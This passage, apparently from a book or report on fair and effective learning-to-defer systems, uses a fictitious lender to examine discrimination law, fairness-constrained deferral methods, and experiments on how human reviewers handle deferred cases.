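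The lender could reply that its aim is accuracy, which is legitimate. It would still have to show that the benefits outweigh the harm and that it could not achieve this aim with a less discriminatory method. Sargeant and colleagues think this defence is likely to fail, partly because the lender could show the prediction with a warning instead of withholding it.

The fictitious lender can better defend group B's higher deferral rate if its reviewers are wrong only 15% of the time. To lower that rate to 15%, it would have to leave 50 more hard applications to the model, which would mean 12.5 more mistakes about group B applicants. If the reviewers were no better than the model, group B applicants would wait longer without getting more accurate decisions.

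Separate thresholds for each group carry a different legal risk. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and apart from narrow exceptions, the law accepts no justification for it, even a good motive. Suppose the lender tries to make waiting times more equal by deferring members of group A below 75% confidence and members of group B below 55%. If the model is 60% confident about an applicant from each group, only the one from group A has to wait for a human decision, purely because of their group. That applicant could complain about the delay, and the applicant from group B could complain about not getting a human decision.

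Sargeant and colleagues argue that even a single threshold for everyone can be direct discrimination, if low confidence is a close enough proxy for a protected characteristic. UK courts have traditionally required an exact correspondence between the proxy and the characteristic, though they have sometimes been flexible. In the lender's case the correspondence is far from exact, because 15% of group A's applications are deferred and 60% of group B's are not. Sargeant and colleagues accept that indirect discrimination will probably be easier to prove.

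Deferral is also not clearly a disadvantage. Applicants the model would have approved lose time, but those it would have refused get another chance. Sargeant and colleagues say that whether human review helps or harms a protected group depends on the facts of each case. As far as they know, theirs is the first legal analysis of such thresholds under UK law, so its conclusions are predictions of what a court would decide.

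## Choosing deferrals to improve a fairness measure

A lender can also choose which cases to defer to close a gap between groups. Suppose two new groups each have 200 fictitious applicants, of whom 100 would repay and 100 would default. The model wrongly approves 10 defaulters in each group, but it wrongly refuses 10 good applicants in group A and 20 in group B. To close this gap, the lender defers 45 of the model's refusals in group B. Of these applicants, 15 would repay and 30 would default. The table shows group B's error rates over all final decisions.

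| | Good applicants refused | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 20% | 10% |
| Reviewer refuses 5 of the 15 good applicants and approves 6 of the 30 defaulters | 10% | 16% |
| Reviewer refuses 12 of the 15 and approves 6 of the 30 | 17% | 16% |

With the first reviewer, 10% of good applicants in each group are refused, but group B's wrongful approval rate is now 6 points higher than group A's. The second reviewer only narrows the gap in wrongful refusals from 10 points to 7, and creates the same 6-point gap in wrongful approvals.

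Many papers measure fairness only on the cases the model keeps. In group B, the model still decides on 85 good applicants and refuses 5 of them, or 6%. That is lower than group A's 10%, and it stays at 6% even if the reviewer refuses every deferred applicant.

### Why the four measures conflict

The fictitious groups above repay at the same rate, which is unusual. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when the rates differ, no decision process that makes mistakes can equalize the false positive rate, the false negative rate and both predictive values across groups.

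The definitions of these measures explain why:

right approvals ÷ wrong approvals = (1 − FNR) ÷ FPR × (good applicants ÷ bad applicants).

For the earlier lender that satisfied equalized odds, the first factor was 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 in both groups. Group A had four good applicants for each bad one, so the lender made 4.5 × 4 = 18 right approvals for each wrong one. Group B had as many good applicants as bad, so the lender made 4.5 right approvals for each wrong one. With equal error rates, approvals must therefore be right more often in group A.

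### Equalizing the measures on the cases the model keeps

Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, found a partial way around this result. They start with a model that is calibrated within each group and let it defer. Suppose a lender's applicants have these scores, where a score of 0.9 means that 90% repay.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 40 |
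| 0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 20 |

Of the 100 applicants in each group, 66 in group A and 42 in group B would repay. With a cut-off of 0.5 for both groups, 81% of approvals are right in A and 75% in B, while 70% of refusals are right in A and 80% in B.

The first method gives each group its own pair of cut-offs. Raising a group's upper cut-off makes its approvals more reliable, and lowering its lower cut-off does the same for its refusals. The lender can defer 12 of the 20 applicants in B who score 0.6, which raises the predictive value of B's approvals to 81%, and 15 of the 20 in A who score 0.4, which raises the predictive value of A's refusals to 80%. Both predictive values are then equal across the groups, with 27 of the 200 applicants deferred. Canetti and colleagues prove that cut-offs that equalize both values always exist if the same scores occur in both groups,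 although the system may have to choose at random among cases exactly on a cut-off. Without deferral, a lender can generally equalize one predictive value but not both.

The method can make other gaps larger. On the cases the model keeps, the false positive rate rises from 38% to 52% in group A and falls from 17% to 10% in group B. The false negative rate falls from 14% to 5% in A and rises from 29% to 34% in B. Group B also faces a stricter standard. At a score of 0.6, the model approves everyone in A but defers most applicants in B. At a score of 0.4, it refuses everyone in B but defers most applicants in A.

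The second method equalizes all four measures on the kept cases. It defers applicants at random, with probabilities that make the distribution of scores among the remaining applicants the same in both groups. For an applicant in group g with score s, the probability of deferral is

q(s, g) = 1 − (1 − Δ) · P\*(s) / P_g(s).

P_g(s) is the share of the group with score s, P\*(s) is the share that score should have among the kept cases, and Δ is the group's overall deferral rate. The lender can choose almost any target P\* whose scores all occur in both groups. A simple choice is to keep the smaller of the two groups' shares at every score. That keeps 10, 20, 20 and 20 applicants per group at the four scores, so Δ is 30%.

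| Score | Chance of deferral in A | Chance of deferral in B | Kept in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 75% | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 0 | 20 |

For example, the formula gives 1 − 0.7 × (20/70) / 0.5 = 60% for group A at a score of 0.9, so the lender defers 30 of those 50 applicants.

The kept cases now look the same in both groups, so any cut-off that ignores group membership gives both groups the same results. The next table uses a cut-off of 0.5. Its last two columns are calculated as if the reviewer never made a mistake.

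| | No deferral: A | No deferral: B | Kept cases: both groups | All final decisions: A | All final decisions: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals that are right | 81% | 75% | 75% | 85% | 77% |
| Refusals that are right | 70% | 80% | 70% | 73% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 38% | 17% | 32% | 29% | 17% |
| False negative rate | 14% | 29% | 23% | 14% | 21% |

All four measures are equal between the groups on the kept cases but unequal over all final decisions, even with a perfect reviewer. The method equalizes repayment rates among the kept cases, where 39 of 70 applicants in each group would repay. It does this by deferring 30 applicants from each group, of whom 27 would repay in A and only 3 in B. The final decisions cover both whole groups, whose repayment rates are 66% and 42%, and still include the model's mistakes, so the impossibility result applies.

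Selective error also rises from 22% to 27%, because the deferrals remove some of the model's easiest cases. The model would have made only 6 mistakes on the 60 deferred applications, so reviewers with an error rate above 10% would make the system less accurate.

Canetti and colleagues discuss how to define an error rate when a model defers some cases. Suppose a model approves half of the people who would default. If it refuses the other half, its false positive rate on the cases it decides is 50%. If it defers the other half, that rate is 100%. Dividing the mistaken approvals by all defaulters, including the deferred ones, gives 50% either way. This second definition counts every deferral as a correct answer, which makes sense only if the reviewer is very accurate.

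### How many cases the method defers on COMPAS

Canetti and colleagues tried both methods on the COMPAS risk scores of 5,278 defendants, 3,175 of them African-American and 2,103 white. The scores run from 1 to 10 and are approximately calibrated.

| Measures equalized on kept cases | Who is deferred | Share of all defendants deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Both predictive values (approximately) | Middle scores in both groups | Under 20% |
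| All four | African-American defendants only | About 36% |
| All four | White defendants only | About 25% |
| All four | The same share of each group | About 25% |

Deferring only white defendants means deferring about two thirds of them. The two-cut-off method produced much stricter results for African-American defendants than for white ones, as it does for group B in the invented example.

The three schemes that equalized all four measures mostly deferred people with very high or very low scores, about whom the model was relatively confident. The method has to remove people at these extremes because the two groups' score distributions differ most there. A confidence threshold instead defers the people about whom the model is least confident.

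Based on these results, Canetti and colleagues tentatively suggest deferring members of the smaller group, which keeps the number of reviews down. But this makes people wait because their group is small, whether or not the model treats that group badly. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which tests fairness corrections for early warning systems, shows why size is a poor guide to disadvantage. Two of the six implementations it tested treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. When groups were defined by residency, this directed the corrections at a group that was already better off.

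The COMPAS experiment included no judge or other reviewer, so it measures how many cases a court would have to hand over, but not whether defendants would be treated more fairly.

### Equal approval rates with a fixed number of reviews

A lender using Canetti and colleagues' second method gets whatever deferral rate the score distributions require. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let it set the rate in advance, separately for each group. Their objective is to minimize selective error, subject to two constraints:

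- the model decides a chosen share of each group, say 90%
- the decisions it makes satisfy statistical parity (equal shares of positive decisions in every group).

The best rule defers cases whose scores fall within a band, set separately for each group. The fairness constraint alone determines the centre of the band, while both constraints affect its width.

The method adjusts a finished model and needs only a new set of applications, without outcomes, because neither constraint depends on who repays. Its guarantee on the constraints therefore holds even if the model's scores are poor. For two groups with 10,000 applications each, a coverage target of 90% and a 95% probability that the guarantee holds, each group's coverage will be within about 2.4 percentage points of the target. The guarantee for fairness is much weaker. It only puts each group's approval rate within 30 points of the overall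 rate, and the lender would need about a million applications per group to reduce this to 3 points.

The method did much better in tests than this worst case. Schreuder and Chzhen tried it on the Adult census data and on German, a set of 1,000 bank customers with credit ratings. The groups were men and women, and deferral rates ranged from 1% to 20%. The method was effective at equalizing the groups' shares of positive decisions. On Adult, moderately low deferral rates were enough to make accuracy on the kept cases match or exceed the original classifier's. However, the original classifier had to decide every case, so any sensible form of deferral would produce part of this gain.

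On the German dataset, deferring just 1% of cases preserved accuracy and made the decisions much fairer. But 1% of the test set is only about 2 people out of 200, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from using different cut-offs for men and women. A lender that wants equal approval rates may therefore need few reviews or none. Rosenblatt and Witter similarly found that methods that decided every case did best on five of six fairness measures, although their abstaining models deferred the most uncertain cases rather than those that would improve fairness.

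Schreuder and Chzhen also warn that they assume reviewers treat the deferred cases accurately and fairly. Even when reviewers do, the final decisions can still differ between groups. In the example with scores, the model approves 40 of the 70 applicants it keeps in each group, which satisfies statistical parity. After a perfect reviewer decides the rest, the lender has approved 67 people in group A and 43 in group B.

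### Putting the constraint on the final decisions

*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) applies the fairness constraint to the combined decisions of the model and the reviewer, because these can be unfair even when the model and the reviewer are each fair on their own.

Suppose a lender has 100 good applicants in each group, half of them employees and half self-employed, and wrongly refuses the following numbers.

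| | Model: employees | Model: self-employed | Reviewer: employees | Reviewer: self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Group B | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Working alone, the model would refuse 20% of good applicants in each group, and so would the reviewer. But if the lender defers all self-employed applicants to the reviewer, it refuses none of the good applicants in group A and 40% of those in group B.

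Charusaie and Samadi's objective is to maximize the accuracy of the final decisions while keeping the gap between groups below a chosen limit. For statistical parity, the best rule compares three numbers for each applicant:

- refusing: the probability that the applicant will default
- approving: the probability that the applicant will repay, minus c
- deferring: the probability that the reviewer will be right, minus c times the probability that the reviewer will approve.

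The system chooses the option with the highest value. A penalty c, positive in one group and negative in the other, is subtracted for every approval, whether the system or the reviewer makes it. Suppose c is 0.1 in group A and −0.1 in group B. An applicant has a 45% chance of repaying, and the reviewer has a 60% chance of being right and a 70% chance of approving. In group A, refusing is worth 0.55, approving 0.35 and deferring 0.53, so the system refuses. In group B, the values are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.67, so the system defers. The rule uses the reviewer's leniency to raise approvals in group B, which requires each applicant's group as an input.

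When there is only one constraint, a simple search over past cases finds the right penalty. Charusaie and Samadi prove that the gap on new cases will exceed the limit by only a small amount, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of past cases. Their guarantee also depends on how well the system estimates probabilities, including those for the reviewer's decisions. Schreuder and Chzhen's guarantee holds regardless of how good these estimates are, but it doesn't cover the reviewer's decisions.

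They tested the method on COMPAS, where only 1,000 of the 7,214 cases had real human predictions. These came from people who had read a short description of each defendant, not from judges. The new method could reach smaller racial gaps in positive decisions than either the fairness penalty of Madras and colleagues or another method that shifts the scores after training. It wasn't necessarily more accurate when the size of the gap didn't matter.

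The second test used income data from 1.6 million census survey records and a simulated reviewer who correctly judged 85% of white people and 60% of others. The system kept the gaps in error rates within the chosen limits on test data, and its accuracy rose as the limits became looser. This is encouraging because the reviewer was heavily biased, but a simulated reviewer's errors are easier to predict than a loan officer's. The impossibility result also applies to this method, so if a lender equalizes its error rates and the groups repay at different rates, the predictive values will still differ.

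### Keeping every group at least as accurate as before

Some ways of making groups more equal make one of them worse off. *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a "no harm" constraint, under which a group's error rate on kept cases may not exceed the original model's error rate for that group by more than the user allows. Within this constraint, the system minimizes errors on kept cases while limiting the gap between groups and the deferral rate in each group. Canetti and colleagues' second method would violate the "no harm" constraint in the example with scores, where the error rate rose from 22% to 27% in both groups.

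Deferral alone may not be enough to meet all these constraints. In one example from Yin and colleagues, a model approves 30% of one group and 70% of the other, and the lender wants a gap of at most 10 points but can defer only 10% of each group. If it defers 10 approvals per 100 applicants in the second group, 60 remain, which is still 30 points above the first group. Yin and colleagues therefore let the system reverse some of the model's answers too. Turning another 20 approvals into refusals leaves 40, which meets the lender's limit, but those 20 applicants are refused without a human looking at their case.

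They also calculate how many decisions a system must defer to satisfy statistical parity. Suppose 30 percentage points more applicants would repay in one group than in the other, and the original model is wrong about 10% of each. If the lender permits a gap of 10 points in approvals, it doesn't have to defer anyone. The system can wrongly refuse 10% of the first group and wrongly approve 10% of the second without exceeding the original error rates. If the lender permits a gap of only 5 points, it must defer at least 5.6% of the first group. The group with more applicants who would repay therefore has to wait for decisions, and "no harm" protects that group's average accuracy but not the individuals whom the system now wrongly refuses.

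For equalized odds, by contrast, Yin and colleagues prove that a solution always exists, even without deferral. This guarantee has limited practical use because it relies on knowing the true outcomes. The first stage of their method decides which past cases to defer or reverse when those outcomes are already known, so it can reverse the model's mistakes. The second stage trains neural networks to imitate those choices on new applicants, whose outcomes are unknown, and no theorem covers how well the imitation works. They report that in experiments their method produced smaller gaps than existing methods at similar deferral rates, without losing accuracy.

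### Deferring decisions that look discriminatory

The methods so far defer people to change a statistic. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) instead look for individual predictions that seem to depend on race or sex, and defer those even if the model is confident.

Their system first looks for subgroups that the model treats differently from otherwise similar people. For example, the model may predict low incomes for black women in their thirties who work in management, but not for most other managers of that age. The system then compares each person in such a subgroup with the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar other people in the training data. If the share with high incomes is more than 30 percentage points greater among the white men, the system marks the prediction as unfair. It defers the unfair predictions,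 along with any others that have low confidence. If there are too many unfair predictions to defer, it defers the most confident of them and reverses the rest.

The table shows results for predicting income when both deferring systems decide about 80% of cases.

| | Accuracy on decided cases | Largest gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 78% | Below 40 points |
| Deferral by confidence | 83% | 40 points |
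| Deferral by confidence and unfairness | 80% | 20 points |

Deferring by confidence reduced the false negative rate for white men but increased it for the other groups. The largest gap was between white men and black women. The new system halved that gap but lowered accuracy by 3 points. On criminal records from Wisconsin, the new system was as accurate as deferral by confidence but narrowed the gaps less.

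The reviewer also sees why the system marked a prediction as unfair. Lenders and colleagues describe two black women whom the model predicted to have low incomes. Many of the white men compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep the prediction. The white men compared with the second had similar education and hours, so a reviewer might overrule it. These decisions are hypothetical, and Lenders and colleagues leave the question of how people actually use such explanations to future user studies.

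More recent work combines fairness with other goals. The medical imaging system of Zhang, Masroor and colleagues has specialized predictors for different subgroups and also lets the model and a doctor decide jointly, under limits on both unfairness and the doctors' workload. But fairness isn't a standard part of new deferral methods. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, for example, puts no constraint on any fairness measure.

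### Who pays for the equality

A lender could use deferral to make its model look fair while its reviewers go on treating one group worse. The methods of Canetti and colleagues, Schreuder and Chzhen, and Yin and colleagues all allow this, because they measure fairness only on the cases the model decides. Canetti and colleagues suggest that people might still consider the whole process "procedurally fair", despite unequal statistics, if the reviewer never errs, but few reviewers meet that standard. Charusaie and Samadi take a better approach and include the reviewer's decisions in the measure. The lender then needs enough of those decisions from each group to predict new ones, and if it has too few, it can claim equality only for its model's decisions.

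Deferral also burdens the person who waits. Canetti and colleagues mention defendants who stay in jail until another hearing, patients who undergo invasive tests, and poor loan applicants who can't wait even though they are very likely to repay. In the example with scores, 60 of the 200 applicants wait for a reviewer. If the reviewer is perfect, 54 of them get the decision the model would have given them at once. The reviewer reverses the model's decision for the other 6, approving 3 who would repay and refusing 3 who would default.

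The lender can spread the waiting by deferring each group at the same rate, though a wait may still do more harm in the poorer group. It can also reduce the harm by deferring only refusals, as in the first example of this section, so that nobody waits for a loan the model would have approved immediately. But deferring only refusals can't match the score distributions in the second example, where all of group A's deferrals have to come from approvals.

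Random deferral is harder to justify to the people affected. In group A, 50 applicants score 0.9, and the lender picks 30 of them by lottery to wait. Nothing in their files is doubtful or unusual. They wait because their group has more high scores than the other group does, and because they lost the draw. A lottery does at least treat people with the same score and group alike, and it may be acceptable if the wait is short and the reviewers are good. But as a use of reviewers' time it is poor, since the model is right about 90% of these applicants, compared with 60% of those who score 0.6. (Using group membership this way also raises the problem of direct discrimination.)

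Lenders and colleagues avoid deferring people at random by deferring someone only when there is a reason to doubt the decision. Their method can't guarantee that the fairness measure will be equal across groups, and its test for similar people may miss relevant differences. Still, it gives the reviewer a specific question to answer, whereas a reviewer who receives a randomly deferred applicant with a score of 0.9 can only repeat the model's work.

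## What reviewers do with the cases they are sent

Most deferral methods assume that a reviewer's accuracy depends only on the case. If a loan officer judges a certain kind of file correctly 85% of the time, the methods use that figure regardless of which files the officer has just read or what the screen shows beside the current one. Mou and colleagues let accuracy vary with a case's position in the sequence, but their simulated reviewers still don't react to the mix of cases or to how the system presents them.

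Getting the assumption wrong can be expensive. The fictitious lender saves 30 units by deferring the 200 hard applications if its reviewers get 15% of them wrong. If the way it selects or presents those applications raises the error rate to 25%, the reviewers make 20 more mistakes and the saving falls to 10 units.

### How deferral changes the mix of cases

Pesenti and colleagues tested which cases reach the reviewer under three methods: a threshold on the model's confidence, a comparison of that confidence with an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy, and the realizable surrogate. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and only 3.21% of the training images showed one. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 48%, 46% and 38% of the images with a collapsed lung. When the model decided only a small share of the images itself, the methods deferred up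 to 100% of those with a collapsed lung. A model that has seen few examples of a class tends to be less sure about it.

These percentages are shares of the rare class, not of the reviewer's queue. Suppose 10,000 new scans have the same mix as the training images, so that 321 show a collapsed lung. The system defers 1,000 scans, of which between 122 and 155 show a collapsed lung. That is 12% to 16% of the queue, about four or five times the share in a random selection. The reviewer therefore gets a more balanced mix, though most of the deferred scans still show no collapsed lung.

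When Pesenti and colleagues removed examples of one class from the training data of three other datasets, that class made up a larger share of the queue. On pictures of galaxies, its share of the deferred cases rose from 53% to 91% with the confidence threshold, from 51% to 90% with the surrogate, and from 46% to 67% with the comparison. On tweets, it rose from about half to about 90% with all three methods. On photographs in ten classes, it rose from around 6% to around 30%.

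A class can fill 90% of a small queue only if it is common among the new cases. A class that makes up 3.21% of new cases, for example, can fill at most a third of a queue that takes 10% of them. The danger is therefore greatest when a class is rare in the training data but common among the new cases. A lender could end up with such a queue if it trained its model during a boom, when hardly anyone defaulted, and kept using it in a recession.

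### How people judge a lopsided queue

To find out whether the mix of cases affects people, Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 participants online and kept the 226 who had not left the browser tab more than once. Each participant saw 150 pictures of galaxies that a model had deferred, and classified each as smooth or non-smooth (with visible features such as spiral arms). The proportion of smooth galaxies was 50% for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third. Everyone read the same instructions, which explained that a model had deferred the images but gave no hint of the mix. Participants got no feedback on their answers.

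The table shows their accuracy. The two figures marked "about" follow from the overall averages.

| Mix of galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People were less accurate on the class they saw more often. Because that class made up most of the images in the lopsided groups, overall accuracy there was about 10 points lower. With both classes counted equally, the three groups averaged 75%, 74% and 72%, and Pesenti and colleagues found no significant difference between them. The lopsided mix changed the kind of mistake people made more than their ability to tell the galaxies apart.

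Participants seem to have kept their answers too close to half and half. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, they answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. If they had been as accurate as the balanced group, they would have answered "smooth" 67% of the time. Accuracy stayed about the same across the three blocks of 50 images, so tiredness or a slow start probably doesn't explain the results.

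Pesenti and colleagues think the test-taker's effect fits their results better than the prevalence effect does. The test-taker's effect occurs when students distrust a long run of the same answer in a multiple-choice test and change one to make the sequence look more random. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things that seldom appear, which other researchers have found in airport security and breast screening. It would have made participants worse on the rare class, but they did better on it.

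Pesenti and colleagues looked for further support in the images on which participants switched from their previous answer. In both lopsided groups, the new answer was wrong more often when it followed a longer run of identical answers. Each extra answer in the run cut the odds of a right answer by about 8% in the mostly smooth group and 5% in the mostly non-smooth group. The balanced group showed no such decline. Unlike the main comparison of accuracy, this analysis was exploratory, and they don't treat it as conclusive.

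Some decline would appear even if nobody reacted to runs. In the mostly smooth group, long runs are usually runs of "smooth", so most switches after them are to "non-smooth", an answer that was wrong about four times in five. If participants had judged every image independently, with the accuracies in the table, 64% of switches after a single answer would have been right, but only 43% after a run of five. The shift towards an even split of answers is better evidence that people's expectations influenced their answers.

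A hospital can't use the galaxy study to predict which mistakes its radiologists will make. In the chest X-ray example, 84% to 88% of the queue shows no collapsed lung, which is close to the 90% in the galaxy study. The prevalence effect would lead radiologists to miss collapsed lungs, while the test-taker's effect would lead them to report too many. The people in the galaxy study were also untrained and had about ten minutes for the whole study, or at most four seconds per image. Radiologists and loan officers usually take longer and know more about what to expect.

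### Telling reviewers that the model deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues, in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), studied how the system should present a deferred case. They asked 198 participants whether there was an animal in each of a series of photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Each participant saw 80 photographs that the model had deferred: 20 with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on half of them.

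The table shows participants' accuracy. The figures for the shown predictions follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

The notice raised accuracy by 3 points on average, and the prediction lowered it by more than 2. Both effects were statistically significant. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people concentrate harder when they know a photograph is difficult, but didn't measure how long people spent on each one.

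All four figures are far below the 96.1% accuracy of individual people on the earlier, mostly easier photographs. People and the model struggled with the same photographs. When participants didn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong.

### Deferring the cases that suit people

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) reports much better results with the method of Raghu and colleagues, which chooses cases according to people's strengths. Each of the 196 participants classified 20 distorted photographs by the object shown, choosing from 16 possible answers. One group got photographs that a model had deferred to people, and knew that the model had chosen them. A second group got photographs from the same set without knowing this, and a control group got a random selection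 from all the photographs.

| | Knew about the deferral | Did not know | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

The model alone would have got only 60% of the deferred photographs right. Across all photographs, the model and the informed group together were 80.0% accurate, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. The averages imply that the model deferred about 17% of the photographs.

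The model picked photographs it expected people to recognize, and the control group had different ones, so the 17-point gain over the control group doesn't show that deferral makes people better at the task. Hemmer and colleagues also conclude that people performed better partly because they felt more confident. But the study measured confidence after the task, when people who had recognized more objects would probably feel more confident anyway.

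Knowing about the deferral made no significant difference to accuracy or satisfaction, which seems to conflict with the benefit that Bondi and colleagues found. But with about 65 people in each group, Hemmer and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of 3 points. The notices also worked differently. In the Serengeti experiment, participants saw the notice only with deferred photographs. In the object experiment, people learned beforehand that the model would choose their photographs, and many of these suited them well. A notice may help most when it identifies a case that needs more effort.

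*Towards Understanding AI Delegation* (Westphal, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) returned to the role of confidence and added people's ability to process visual information. It appears to analyse the same experiment, so it isn't an independent replication. Bondi and colleagues also gave their test to two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs. The notice helped both, but the combined effects of the notice and the prediction differed slightly. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their specific results to hold for every task or level of expertise.

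### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgment close to an initial answer or number. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, for example by accepting a wrong recommendation or overlooking a problem that the machine didn't flag. A loan officer who sees "refuse, 55% confidence" may anchor on refusal and look only for reasons to depart from it, or may show automation bias by assuming that the recommendation reflects something in the file.

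In the Serengeti experiment, showing people the model's prediction increased their agreement with it by 8 percentage points. The increase was 11.6 points when people were unsure of their answer and 4.5 when they were sure. This is a particular problem for deferral, because reviewers are likely to be unsure about many deferred cases.

Without the deferral notice, seeing a wrong prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than chance. Seeing a right prediction raised it by only 5.1 points. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to how often people would have agreed with the model anyway. When people saw no message, their answers matched 70% of the model's right predictions but only 45% of its wrong ones, so seeing a wrong prediction could change more answers.

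These two effects balance when the model is right on 63% of the deferred cases, since 0.63 × 5.1 is about equal to 0.37 × 8.7. The fictitious lender's model is right on 60% of the hard applications, so showing its predictions to the loan officers would reduce their accuracy by less than half a percentage point if they reacted like the people in the experiment. If the model were right on 75%, showing the predictions would raise their accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points.

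Professionals may react less strongly to advice. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts, mostly in the United States. It finds that judges often override the scores, which have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. There is little evidence on when these overrides make decisions better or worse. Green found that people often override good advice and follow bad advice, so the court findings don't show that anchoring would be harmless in lending.

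Hiding the prediction prevents anchoring only if the reviewer can't guess what it was. If the lender defers only refusals, reviewers soon learn that the model would have refused every case they see. Sorting the queue by score gives them the same information. A mixture of approvals and refusals in random order reveals less, as long as the file contains no other trace of the score.

### Showing an uncertain prediction with a warning

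Sargeant and colleagues prefer "selective friction" to "selective abstention", in which the system withholds uncertain predictions. Under selective friction, the system always shows its prediction. It adds its confidence only when that is below the threshold, as a warning that should slow the reviewer down. In their setting a person decides every case, but a lender could use friction just for the cases its model defers.

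Sargeant and colleagues argue that friction gives the reviewer more information and makes the process more transparent. Withholding the prediction leaves the reviewer to decide the hardest cases without help, and human judgment has its own biases. But they acknowledge that people often misunderstand confidence scores and that too little research compares the two approaches. Their case rests mainly on legal and ethical arguments, not on a test of which approach produces better decisions.

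The Serengeti experiment is a rough comparison. People who saw the deferral notice were right 61.9% of the time without the prediction and about 59% with it. This favours withholding predictions, but the experiment was close to the worst case for showing them, because the model was right on only half of the photographs. A calibrated model with two possible answers is usually right on more than half of the cases it defers. The notice also gave no confidence figure, so it was a weaker warning than the one Sargeant and colleagues propose.

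The lender could also add friction by delaying the prediction. Reviewers would record their own decision before seeing the prediction, and could then change their decision. The prediction could not influence the first decision, but it could still help reviewers notice something they had missed. This takes more time, and reviewers who expect to see the prediction may put less effort into the first decision. Before adopting this method, the lender should try it on old files and compare both decisions with the known outcomes.

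### Designing the review screen and the instructions

It is safest to start by showing reviewers the evidence and hiding the model's prediction. If the model could not read an employer's letter, the screen should open with that letter, since reading it is what the reviewer can add to the model's work. The lender should show the prediction only if it improves decisions in a test with its own reviewers.

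Hiding the prediction can waste information when the reviewer and the model have different information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which a system is right half the time however it divides the cases between the model and an expert, but a predictor that combines the model's signal with a fact from the expert does better. In lending, the reviewer may know an applicant's income from the letter while the model has data on the applicant's other debts, and neither fact may be enough alone. The lender could have the reviewer enter the income and then run the model again. This is no longer deferral if the model makes the final decision, but it may be a better use of the reviewer's time on such files.

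Reviewers should also know why they have received a case. "The model couldn't read the employer's letter" is more useful than "the model was unsure", because the reviewer then knows what to check rather than only to take care. The stated reason must also be true. If a significance trigger sends a case on which the model was 97% confident, a notice that the model was unsure may lead the reviewer to look for a source of doubt that doesn't exist. The notice should explain what the applicant could lose and what the reviewer should judge, for example whether there is a good excuse for the missed payments.

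Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. They didn't test this, and the wording could matter. Telling reviewers that 90% of these applicants default might stop them from trying to balance their answers, but it could also anchor their judgment against the other 10%. It would be safer to say that long runs of the same answer are normal and that each file needs its own judgment.

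The lender can also make the queue more balanced by adding ordinary cases. Suppose 90 of 100 deferred applicants would default and 10 would repay. Adding 20 files from people who repaid reduces the share of defaulters to 75%. Adding 80 instead reduces it to 50% but nearly doubles the work. At 0.1 units per review, the 20 extra reviews cost 2 units and the 80 cost 8.

These files should come from closed cases. The lender already knows how those loans turned out, so it can choose the right number of each kind. If it added new, easy applications instead, it would have to guess their outcomes, and its reviewers would make more mistakes on them than the model does. The galaxy study does not show that added files would help, because it compared different mixes of deferred images and added no ordinary ones. If the model defers a class because it was trained on too few examples, the lender should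 also collect more of them for training.

Reviewers need enough time to use the information that makes them worth consulting. If checking a letter takes ten minutes and the lender allows three, the reviewer will have to guess. Both the galaxy and Serengeti experiments asked for quick judgments about pictures, so neither shows how long a loan officer needs. The lender can find out by giving reviewers the same kinds of old files under different time limits and comparing their accuracy. (Long queues and fatigue add to the problem.)

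Extra information can help reviewers or distract them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts that only a judge can see, such as an expression of remorse, from distractions such as a defendant's general demeanour. A loan officer who phones an applicant may learn about a new job but may also react to the applicant's accent. The lender can reduce this risk by giving reviewers a list of missing facts to ask about, with space for unexpected circumstances.

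Reviewers need the authority to approve, refuse or ask the applicant for more documents. This authority also matters for the legal tests of meaningful human involvement. If reviewers see the model's prediction, overruling it shouldn't take more effort than accepting it. Reviewers who have to write an explanation only when they disagree with the model have a reason to agree, so the lender should ask for the same explanation either way.

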